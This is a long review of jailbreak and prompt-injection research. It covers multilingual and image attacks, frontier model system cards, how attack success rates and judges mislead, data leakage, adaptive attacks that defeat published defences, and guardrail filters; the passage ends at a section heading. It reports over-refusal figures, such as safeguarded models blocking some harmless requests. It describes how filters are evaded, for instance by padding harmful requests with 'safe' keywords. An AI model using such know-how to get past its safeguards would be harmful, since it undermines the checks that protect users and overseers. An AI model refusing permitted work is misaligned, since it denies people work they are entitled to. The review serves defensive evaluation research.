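Pictures raised the success rate in 19 of the 21 combinations. Language alone made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini, which gave harmful answers to 1% or 2% of typed requests in every language. The large increases came mostly when a picture was combined with a less widely used language. Mismatched generalisation would predict this, because such inputs differ from the typical safety example in both format and language. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 mini did worse on pictures of German, a well-resourced language, than on pictures of Czech.

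The jailbreak in the system prompt raised the attack success rate for typed requests in every language on Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL, but hardly affected GPT-4.1 mini. Combined with pictures, it often made GPT-4.1 mini safer. In Valencian, for example, the rate fell from 32% to 21%. Derner and Batistič suggest that the added prompt may sometimes trigger the model's safety training.

Models that refused less often did not always give more harmful answers. GPT-4.1 mini refused 54% of the Slovenian pictures and gave harmful answers to 21%, so at least a quarter of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful. The translations came from software, and the researchers checked only some of them, so awkward wording may explain part of the difference between languages. All seven languages use the Latin alphabet.

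Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Lingua-SafetyBench*, argue that tests of this kind rely too much on pictures of text and miss more realistic cases, in which the image and the words have related content. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared US English with Mexican Spanish on four models, using 363 scenarios, and found that vulnerability depended on the language even in large, recent models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

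### Very long inputs

Safety training has mostly used short conversations, but models now accept book-length inputs. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, tried to close this gap with 17,000 training examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Each pairs a long text and a question with a safe answer. In some examples only the question is a problem, while in others part or all of the long text is harmful.

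The study fine-tuned six open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with similarly long inputs. In each question, one option is a safe and relevant answer, and another is an unsafe answer that shows awareness of the danger. The share of safe choices rose for all six models, by 3.4 to 15.1 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B improved most, from 51.4% to 66.5%, which put it above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 60.7%. These scores don't measure how often jailbreaks succeed, because choosing a safe answer from a list is easier than writing one.

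To test whether the length of the examples mattered, Huang and colleagues also trained on the same questions and answers without the long texts, mixing in the same general long-text data in both cases. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 43.2% to 50.4% with the short version and to 54.5% with the full one. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.4% to 59.1% with the short version and to 63.7% with the full one. Length helped, but the short version produced more than 60% of the improvement. Two older safety datasets helped both models much less, which suggests that the choice of tasks mattered at least as much as length.

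The gains carried over to short jailbreaks. On SALAD-Bench, an existing safety benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's safety score rose from 7.3 to 41.7 on harmful questions with attacks added. Raising the maximum length of training examples from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens improved Llama 3.1 8B's score on the long test from 50.6% to 56.9%, but lowered its SALAD-Bench score from 27.6 to 17.7.

### Frontier models in late 2026

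The workshop experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, most of which were not the strongest of their time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, Xander Davies described tests of leading models by his team at the UK AI Security Institute. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests and let a user carry out a harmful process that needs many exchanges with the model. It had found such jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, though this took far more effort than before.

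Davies said the team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, because companies concentrate their protection on a narrow set of dangers. A model can therefore look robust in its developer's report and still produce toxic text for a casual user on the day of its release. Protection also varied considerably between companies.

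OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as its most robust frontier model to date. OpenAI first tested the model without the classifiers that help block jailbreaks in the finished product. In the model's system card, it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for help with cyberattacks in this setting, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can exaggerate progress. In the card's fixed set of attacks, for instance, other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to score badly.

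Better evidence comes from attacks that Astra's training did not include. Half of the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. In another test, attackers that OpenAI had also kept out of training held conversations with Astra and changed their approach after each answer. Astra still resisted them better than earlier models did. This suggests that robustness training can also protect against attacks it did not use, where mismatched generalisation predicts weaknesses.

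A model passes the conversation test only if it withstands all n attempts. This is difficult because even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

OpenAI then tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. Known jailbreaks for cyberattacks, and systematic variations on them, produced no working exploits on the benchmark it used. Automated searches did find new jailbreaks that yielded help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. These searches had access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which outside attackers don't have. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that unlocked forbidden help while leaving the model's abilities sufficiently intact. OpenAI nevertheless calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and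 thinks some universal ones probably exist for any model of this type.

In at least one outside test, the model that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

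Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. It accepts that the model's classifiers will block some harmless work, because it chose a wider safety margin to account for the model's greater skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic's finding does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and there is no settled scale for severity. Anthropic published what it called an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks when it made the earlier Fable 5 available again. The need for a framework had become clear soon after Fable 5's launch, when a hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. OpenAI and Anthropic use different attacks and different definitions of success, so comparing their reports can't show which company's models are harder to jailbreak.

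## How far can published attack and defence figures be trusted?

An attack success rate (ASR) depends not only on the model but also heavily on how the researchers ran the test. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes it as a function of the set of requests, the model, the judge that decides which answers count as successes, and the protocol, which includes the number of attempts. The project rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them under the same conditions. The ASR against a single model still ranged from 0% to 94%, depending on the attack.

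### Which requests, and how many attempts

Researchers often take their harmful requests from public lists such as AdvBench and HarmBench. *The AI Safety Illusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises both lists for overusing words that signal bad intent and for including many similar requests. Obvious wording makes a request easier to refuse than one a careful attacker would write. Near-duplicates can raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR) misleadingly, because one weakness or one well-defended topic is counted many times.

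The mix of topics in a test also affects the results. Davies's team found one model far harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds of harm, so a test of mostly biology questions would make that model look much safer than a general test would.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, this gives about 10% for ten attempts, the 63% mentioned earlier for 100, and 95% for 300. A paper that allows one attempt per request and a paper that allows 100 could therefore report 1% and 63% for the same attack on the same model.

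A perfect score is weak evidence that a defence stops every attack. The same formula gives a defence that lets through 3% of attempts about a 5% chance of stopping 100 in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Real attempts are often not independent, and an average success rate can hide this. Suppose researchers try each of 100 requests ten times and get 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 2% per attempt. If the attempts were independent, about 18% of the requests would be expected to succeed at least once. The actual share could be 20%, if each success came from a different request, or only 2%, if two requests worked every time. In the second case, more attempts on the other 98 requests may achieve nothing. Repeating a prompt is also useless against a model that always gives the same answer to it.

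An attacker who learns from each answer can do better than the formula predicts, because p rises from one attempt to the next. In the *Jailbreak Foundry* tests, trying many independent variants worked better against some target models, while using the model's answers to improve an attack worked better against others. A company can limit k by suspending accounts after a few suspicious messages.

### Who decides that a jailbreak worked

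The simplest judge is a program that looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) describes a model that was asked to advertise laundry detergent to children as something to eat. The model warned about the dangers instead, but the program counted a successful jailbreak because the warning didn't start with a phrase on its list. Many researchers now use another language model as the judge, but this can fail too. In another example from the same paper, such a judge accepted an off-topic answer that gave the attacker no help.

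Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking How to Evaluate Language Model Jailbreak*, argued that a single yes-or-no verdict combines different questions. Their paper, which was on the AISec programme in 2025, proposes three separate measures:

- Safeguard violation: the answer contains something the provider's rules forbid, whatever the user asked.
- Informativeness: the answer gives relevant information about what the user wanted.
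- Relative truthfulness: the information is accurate for the user's purpose. A false news story can pass if the user asked for one.

Which measures matter depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to embarrass the provider needs only a safeguard violation, while someone who wants help with a crime needs all three. A reply that accepts a request for malware but contains only a function for adding two numbers is no use to the second attacker.

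Cai and colleagues tested existing judges on 250 pairs of harmful requests and answers, which they collected using three kinds of attack. Three annotators labelled the answers on each measure. Two of them worked independently on each item, then settled their differences. Agreement before this discussion was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then compared the annotators' labels with the verdicts of a phrase-matching program, a trained classifier and a language-model judge.

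They published each judge's accuracy, its precision (the share of its claimed successes that people also counted) and its recall (the share of people's successes that it found). These scores imply the following ASRs, in per cent, for the same answers:

| Who judged | Optimised text | Changed generation settings | Prompts written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 28 | 93 | 40 |
| Trained classifier | 1 | 77 | 4 |
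| Language-model judge | 33 | 54 | 30 |
| People, safeguard violation only | 57 | 64 | 38 |
| People, all three measures | 28 | 33 | 36 |

For attacks that change generation settings, a paper could have reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 93% or 33% from the same answers, depending on how it scored them. For optimised text, phrase matching gives the same 28% as people using all three measures, but this is a coincidence, as only 15 of the 28 answers counted by phrase matching were also counted by people. The trained classifier found only one of the 57 safeguard violations in that column.

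When judged by people using their strictest standard, the three attacks were about equally successful, but phrase matching makes one appear more than twice as successful as either of the others. The attacks still can't be compared fairly across the columns, because the first two were tested with 100 requests each on Llama 2 and the third with 50 requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Some errors came from answers that mixed refusal with compliance. In the optimised-text set, 32% of the answers contained a refusal phrase but violated the safeguards. Other errors came from answers that only repeated the user's harmful request, which a judge can mistake for harmful content.

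Cai and colleagues built their own judge, which splits an answer into segments, discards repetitions and unfinished sentences, and has GPT-4 assess the rest on the three measures. Its best version agreed with people on 84% to 98% of answers, depending on the measure and the attack. They chose that version after seeing preliminary results, so these figures may be too high. All the models involved are also now old.

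Reported agreement with human labels is higher for newer judges. *JailMeter* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the answer captures the malicious intent and completely answers the original question. It agreed with human labels on all but nine of the 330 answers in its own test set (97.27%). None of the 330 answers was a refusal, yet the published scores imply that people counted fewer than a quarter of them as successful jailbreaks. The set is meant to be difficult, so the share could be higher in ordinary tests, but the absence of a refusal is weak evidence of success.

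Another approach is to write down in advance what a harmful answer to each question must include. *GuidedBench*, which examined 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022, found that existing tests lacked such criteria. Its guidelines reduced the variance between judges by at least 76%. This greater consistency doesn't prove that the figures are accurate, because the judges could share a mistake.

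The risk of a false success also grows with repeated attempts, because an automated search normally stops at the first answer its judge accepts. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, and its errors are independent, about 63% of searches will report a false success within 100 failed attempts. Researchers can correct for this by having people check the claimed successes, but this won't find successes the judge missed.

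### When the test is in the training data

Even with a reliable judge, a defence can score well because its training data included the test material or something very close to it. This is what "data leakage" usually means in machine learning. *PromptLeaks*, by Sauwens, Knuts and colleagues at KU Leuven, assesses data leakage in guardrails and automated jailbreak tools. It won one of the two Distinguished Paper Awards at AISec 2026.

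According to the page for a dataset built for a thesis on the same problem, *Independent Jailbreak Datasets for LLM Guardrail Evaluation*, on average more than 65% of the test prompts in popular red-teaming tools were also in the training data of the jailbreak classifiers examined. The tools included garak, which Krishna and colleagues used in their comparison of reasoning models. A classifier could block all the overlapping prompts by memorising them and still miss new attacks.

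*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on public prompts and on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points.

With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, too small to explain a fall of 57 points. Young suspects that the public prompts were in Qwen3Guard's training data, which is plausible, but doesn't show that they were. The new prompts also differed in kind from the public ones. Many presented a harmful request as research or business, which may have made it harder to recognise.

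Researchers can check directly for leakage between training and test data. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for agents, searched the training data for the closest match to each test example. It found little overlap in the instructions but more in the tool descriptions. It then removed the training examples with very similar tools and retrained the guardrail, and performance did not systematically worsen. Retraining gives better evidence than a similarity score alone because it tests whether the overlap affected the result.

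Even a test without leakage can become outdated. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *JailbreaksOverTime* that the share of jailbreaks a detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months as the attacks changed. An attack success rate (ASR) also applies only to the model version tested, since later fine-tuning can change the rate.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

Fixed lists of attacks are easy to run and repeat, and they let researchers compare several defences on the same attacks. But anyone trying to defeat a particular defence will change the attack when it fails, and only adaptive tests include this step.

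*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. Most of the original papers had reported an attack success rate near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

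| Type of defence | Number re-tested | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for two; up to 98% for the third |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% for three; 71% for the fourth |
| Checks based on hidden information | 2 | Up to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Two of the prompt-based defences had an attack success rate as low as 1% on a fixed test. One of the trained models had a reported rate of 2% on the same benchmark, which rose to 96% in the re-test. Secrecy helped MELON, a defence with a hidden check, a little. Nasr and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

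The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, which removes the main worry about automated judges. They organised a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, one automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Even an automated adaptive test can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

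The figures from Nasr and colleagues show that a near-zero ASR on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of security, since a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. Researchers had already learned this with image recognition, partly from a 2017 AISec paper in which Carlini and Wagner showed how to bypass ten methods for detecting manipulated images. The figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences, however, because Nasr and colleagues largely followed each original paper's test and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence.

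### Is an unlimited attacker a fair standard?

The developer of a defence could reply that few real attackers have this much time, computing power and skill. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, and say they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. By that standard, a defence that lengthens a successful attack from ten minutes to a month does no better than one that has no effect. The difference could matter a great deal to a company worried mainly about casual misuse, and Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

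Real attackers may also get less feedback. In some of the filter tests, the attack could use the filter's confidence score, which a commercial product might not reveal. Someone who plants an injection in an e-mail may never find out whether it worked, let alone get thousands of chances to improve it.

Parts of this objection have good answers. Attackers can practise on their own copy of a system and use the finished attack elsewhere, much as Das and colleagues refined their e-mail attacks and then tested them on new cases. One skilled person can also publish an attack for others to use. The competition participants had limited information and feedback but still defeated every defence they faced, although several hundred people working on the same problem is a lot of effort.

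Security researchers accept defences, such as encryption, that an attacker could break only with an impossible amount of computation. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours offers no comparable protection. This seems right for an agent with access to a bank account or a company's private files. For a low-stakes chatbot, the need for a day of expensive computation may deter most attackers.

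The disagreement is partly about what a defence is for, and a single ASR can't settle it. Researchers could report how the ASR rises with the attacker's number of attempts, computing power and knowledge. A company could then compare the effort an attack takes with what the attacker would gain. Davies's estimates of the time needed to jailbreak a model are a rough measure of this kind, and a better indication of how well a user is protected than a near-zero ASR on a public list.

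## Can a filter catch these attacks before the model acts on them?

Separate guardrail filters mostly failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. *JailbreaksOverTime* explains that filters still have a practical advantage because a company can retrain a small detector every week, while a large model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

### How the detectors decide

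The simplest detector is a trained classifier. Researchers collect thousands of messages, label each one as an attack or as harmless, and fine-tune a small language model on them. The classifier then gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the application blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. These classifiers need little compute, but some accept only short texts. Meta's PromptGuard takes 512 tokens at a time, so anyone checking a longer document has to split it and use the highest score of any piece.

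Another option is to send the message to a general-purpose language model with a description of what to look for, and have it answer yes or no. This requires no training data collection, but the running costs are high. Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues (2025) point out in *LeakSealer* that using a language model as a guard doubles a provider's model calls. Their cheaper alternative groups past conversations by similarity, has a person label one example from each group, and trains a light classifier on the result. On their own dataset of leaked personal information, it scored 0.97 on a combined measure of precision and recall (1 is perfect), compared with 0.84 for Meta's Llama Guard.

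A known-answer check uses a model's weakness to injection as a warning sign. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The application generates a random string of seven characters, the secret key k.
2. It gives a separate detection model g an instruction s to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. It then attaches the untrusted text x.
3. If the key appears in the answer, the application treats x as clean. If the key is missing, something in x has probably distracted the model, and the application treats x as contaminated.

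The check treats x as contaminated if k ∉ g(s ‖ x), meaning that the expected answer k is missing from the detection model g's output when it reads the test instruction s followed by x. An early comparison, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), found this check the most effective of the existing detectors, although it missed injections that didn't override the test instruction. To catch these, DataSentinel fine-tunes the detection model to be unusually easy to distract. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a detector can itself be attacked, because it reads the attacker's text in the same input as its own instruction.

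The fourth type of filter examines inputs and outputs together, so it doesn't have to predict the answer from the request alone or assess the answer without context it may need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, called an exchange classifier. It scores the user's message first and then keeps scoring the conversation as the model writes its answer, so the application can stop the answer partway through. With an agent, the check has to finish before the application runs a tool.

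### Why 1% is a high rate of false alarms

Suppose an application receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages.

- Attacks caught: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Of the 10,940 alarms, 950 (8.7%) are real. In general, if a share π of messages are attacks, and the filter flags a share d of attacks and a share f of harmless messages, the share of alarms that are real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

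Catching all 1,000 attacks would barely change this, since only 9.1% of the filter's alarms would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that figure to 49%, which is why careful studies report how many attacks a detector catches at a fixed, very low false alarm rate.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the application handles flagged messages. If it blocks them all, thousands of people are refused for harmless messages. If it sends them to staff, the staff must read more than eleven for each attack they find. Agents make the problem worse because a filter may check the result of every step. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a harmless 20-step task has an 18% chance of being interrupted (1 − 0.99²⁰).

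### Missed attacks and over-defence in context

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) measured how often five small classifiers and two language-model judges missed attacks and how often they flagged harmless messages. They created messages for six kinds of assistant, covering shopping, Covid, films, shares, travel and Python programming. Each attack placed a malicious instruction inside a request that suited the assistant. The harmless messages included words that often occur in attacks, so a detector that relied on those words would flag them.

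The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the six subjects, in per cent. Kholkar and Ahuja tested their own detector, CaptureGuard, on only three of them.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 15–31 | 27–82 |
| InjecGuard | 36–100 | 1–100 |
| PromptGuard | 0 | 24–100 |
| Deepset | 0–1 | 17–100 |
| Fmops | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 7–16 | 3–13 |
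| Llama 3.2 1B as judge | 58–76 | 20–63 |
| CaptureGuard | 0–0.2 | 0–2 |

PromptGuard caught every attack, but only by flagging nearly everything in five of the six subjects. GPT-4o had the best balance among the existing detectors, but Kholkar and Ahuja acknowledge that it may have had an advantage because it generated much of the test data.

Two rows look suspicious. InjecGuard was wrong about almost every message in five subjects. Fmops flagged nothing, although in earlier published results it wrongly flagged about 94% of the harmless messages in NotInject, a test of over-defence. Swapped "attack" and "harmless" labels could explain both results, and neither is good evidence of how these detectors behave in use.

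CaptureGuard is three separate classifiers, for films, shares and Python. Kholkar and Ahuja trained each one on their generated messages for that subject and on 26 public datasets. Its error rates were close to zero on new messages from the same generator, but much higher on other data. It caught only 55% of the injections in BIPIA, an outside benchmark, compared with 68% for InjecGuard. It correctly passed 79% of the harmless messages in NotInject, compared with 87% for InjecGuard. Its near-perfect scores are therefore probably due in large part to the similarity between its training and test data. This is a milder problem than the direct overlap that *PromptLeaks* examines.

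A company could still benefit from this approach by training a detector on examples from its own application, but it would need to test the detector on messages from another source. CAPTURE covers only single messages typed by a user, so we can learn little from its results about injections in web pages or e-mails.

### Detectors that learn keywords

High rates of over-defence suggest that some detectors respond to particular words rather than to what a message asks for. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on filters for harmful requests in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*. Shortcut learning is when a model relies on a superficial feature that happened to correlate with the right answer in its training data.

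They started with the training data of WildGuard, a filter with 7 billion parameters. To find words that went with each label, they calculated a quantity called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here w is a word and y is a label, "safe" or "harmful". The score is high if the word is common and appears much more often with one label than the other. Question words and the question mark scored highest for "safe", because the safe examples were mostly questions, while the harmful ones were often commands.

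The researchers then assembled lists of words associated with the harmful label. The lists were meaningless and contained no request, but WildGuard and another filter, NemoGuard, rejected more of them as they got longer. When the researchers added words associated with the safe label to 683 harmful requests, WildGuard accepted 20 of the requests and NemoGuard accepted 135. Judging by their scores on the same benchmark, they would have accepted about 5 and 40 without the added words. Both filters therefore use the shortcut, NemoGuard much more than WildGuard, but NemoGuard still blocked most of the harmful requests.

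Tasawong and colleagues also ran six filters on six public benchmarks. WildGuard's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 98.4% on XSTest but only 39.9% on ORBench. The safe prompts in XSTest have a similar mix of keywords to WildGuard's training data, while those in ORBench contain far more words associated with harm. Keywords can explain only part of this gap at most, because WildGuard's precision was 68.8% on JailbreakBench, where the safe prompts differ even more from the training data. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains, as in the example of a million messages.

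To reduce the influence of keywords without retraining, Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords. They ran WildGuard on the shuffled version and subtracted part of that score from the original. At full strength, correcting for harmful keywords raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0%, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe keywords raised the share caught to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. WildGuard had relied on the keywords to classify many prompts correctly, so removing their influence reduced one kind of error and increased another. The researchers conclude that developers need to address the problem during training, with more varied data and methods that reward attention to intent.

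### One filter for 132 languages

A filter trained mostly on English has even less relevant training data for judging a request in Nepali. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) addresses this with three components. The first identifies the language, the second translates the text into English, and the third, which has 3 billion parameters, writes a short assessment and then labels the text safe or unsafe. X-Guard checks requests and answers for harmful content, not for prompt injection.

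To train the safety component, they gathered about 100,000 texts and labeled a text unsafe if at least two of several existing models judged it so. For the translator, they used Google's translation service to translate about 39,000 model answers into 132 languages. This produced roughly 5 million pairs, and they trained on a million of them. They suspected that ordinary translation models had been trained on too little harmful text to translate it well.

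X-Guard labelled 97.2% of the English test texts correctly, compared with 92.4% for the larger Llama Guard 3. Across all 132 languages, X-Guard's accuracy was 70.4%. The same 500 texts were translated into every language, so the drop comes from the change of language. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to failures of X-Guard's translator, which originally covered about 50 languages and had limited data for the rest.

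Results were uneven even in widely spoken languages. X-Guard beat Llama Guard 3 in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai but lost in French (70.4% to 87.2%), Italian and Spanish. On 100 prompts that mixed several languages, half of them harmful, X-Guard got 83% right and Llama Guard 3 got 62%.

These figures measure agreement with a panel of language models, since the panel also labelled the test texts. Machine-translated English also differs from what a Nepali speaker would write, and the researchers say X-Guard may miss slang and culturally specific harm. They describe the system as a proof of concept that needs further work before production use.

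### How detectors age

Jailbreaks also change over time. To study this, *JailbreaksOverTime* assembled a dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated from late February to late December 2023. The increase in missed attacks mentioned earlier, from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, comes from this dataset.

The harmless requests came from real chatbot users, while most of the jailbreaks simulate real use. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them, and found 76 suitable jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten at random, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and paired each with a different harmful question, which gave 3,000 examples. They took another 900 from online forums, then checked and relabelled them.

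They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the first month of data and tested three ways of using it afterwards. The table gives the percentage of later jailbreaks each caught.

| Detector | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8 | 99.7 |

In the third version, the previous week's detector labels each week's messages, and the researchers add those messages to the training data as if the labels were correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, with no human labelling after the first month. PromptGuard caught 86.9% of jailbreaks at the higher false alarm rate.

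Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's detector still recognised most of the new ones and could learn their features before they changed further. It was less reliable when the researchers labelled only the first week of data. The self-trained detector then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with a 0.3% false-alarm rate, compared with 99.8% caught with continued human labelling. When it was also retrained only once a month, it caught 95.6%, about the same as a detector that was never retrained.

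A sudden change in the jailbreaks hurt detection much more. The researchers generated jailbreaks with two automated methods that were not in the dataset. Of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught only 14% from one method and 10% from the other.

For such cases, they built a second system that tests what a suspicious prompt does. It starts only after a moderation tool has flagged the model's answer as harmful. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the question it came with, and the system tries the jailbreak on ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. It caught 79% and 51% of the successful automated attacks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks with 1% false alarms. It works better as a way to alert staff to new attacks than as a replacement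 for the first detector.

The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. This is a serious limitation because the system learns from its own verdicts, which an attacker could try to change gradually. Attackers can also target existing filters directly. In the LLMSEC volume edited by Derczynski and colleagues, Hackett and colleagues report evading six prominent detectors, including products from Microsoft and Meta, with complete success in some cases.

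### What developers report for their own filters

The developers of the largest models report much better results, though for a narrower task. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's system, which used one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the answer. Both screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues say this limited its practical use.

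Further testing found jailbreaks in which neither the message nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Anthropic then built the exchange classifier, which was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute than the version it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute by using a linear probe for most of the classification. As a model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It averages its scores over successive tokens so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer.

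The probe takes little computation because it uses internal numbers the model has already produced. The researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The final system runs the probe on all traffic and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier. It then combines their scores, which works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. This method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that builds on another developer's closed model can't add a probe itself.

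Anthropic paid people to attack four successive versions. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities / attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
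| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version uses 3.5% as much compute as the first one in the table, which doesn't mean it adds 3.5% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. The refusal rate fell by less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

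The evidence that the final version is harder to defeat is also weaker than it looks in the table. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and at the third version's rate about 1.7, so finding only one in the final version could be luck. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds.

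More impressively, an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version produced no universal jailbreak, defined in this test as one that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the third version either, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Attackers who disguise their requests to get past a filter may also get worse answers. Two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 reduced its score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

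At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the filter would refuse 500 in a million messages, including any real attacks it caught, compared with 9,990 false alarms in the earlier example. Anthropic measured this rate in December 2025 by running the filter in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. Most of that traffic presumably has nothing to do with weapons, so the rate could be much higher for a chemist or biologist. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

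OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and only conversations that do go to a second stage, which takes more compute. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, gives some idea of the effect on people whose legitimate work is close to what the safeguards block. With safeguards on, the model refused almost one in twenty harmless requests.

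Anthropic's figures cover jailbreaks on a few catastrophic subjects, where a developer can specify in advance what the filter should block. An injected instruction to forward an e-mail has no forbidden subject, and the same words may be a legitimate request from the user. The results therefore don't show that a similar filter would protect an e-mail agent. They also don't cover the wider range of failures in RealHarm, a collection of public incidents on which existing guardrails left significant gaps.

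## Can a model be trained to ignore injected instructions?

A standard model's input does not record who wrote each part, so several research groups have tried to add this information and train the model to use it. The model would then treat an instruction on a web page as text to summarise rather than as a command to follow.

### Marking untrusted text and ranking its sources

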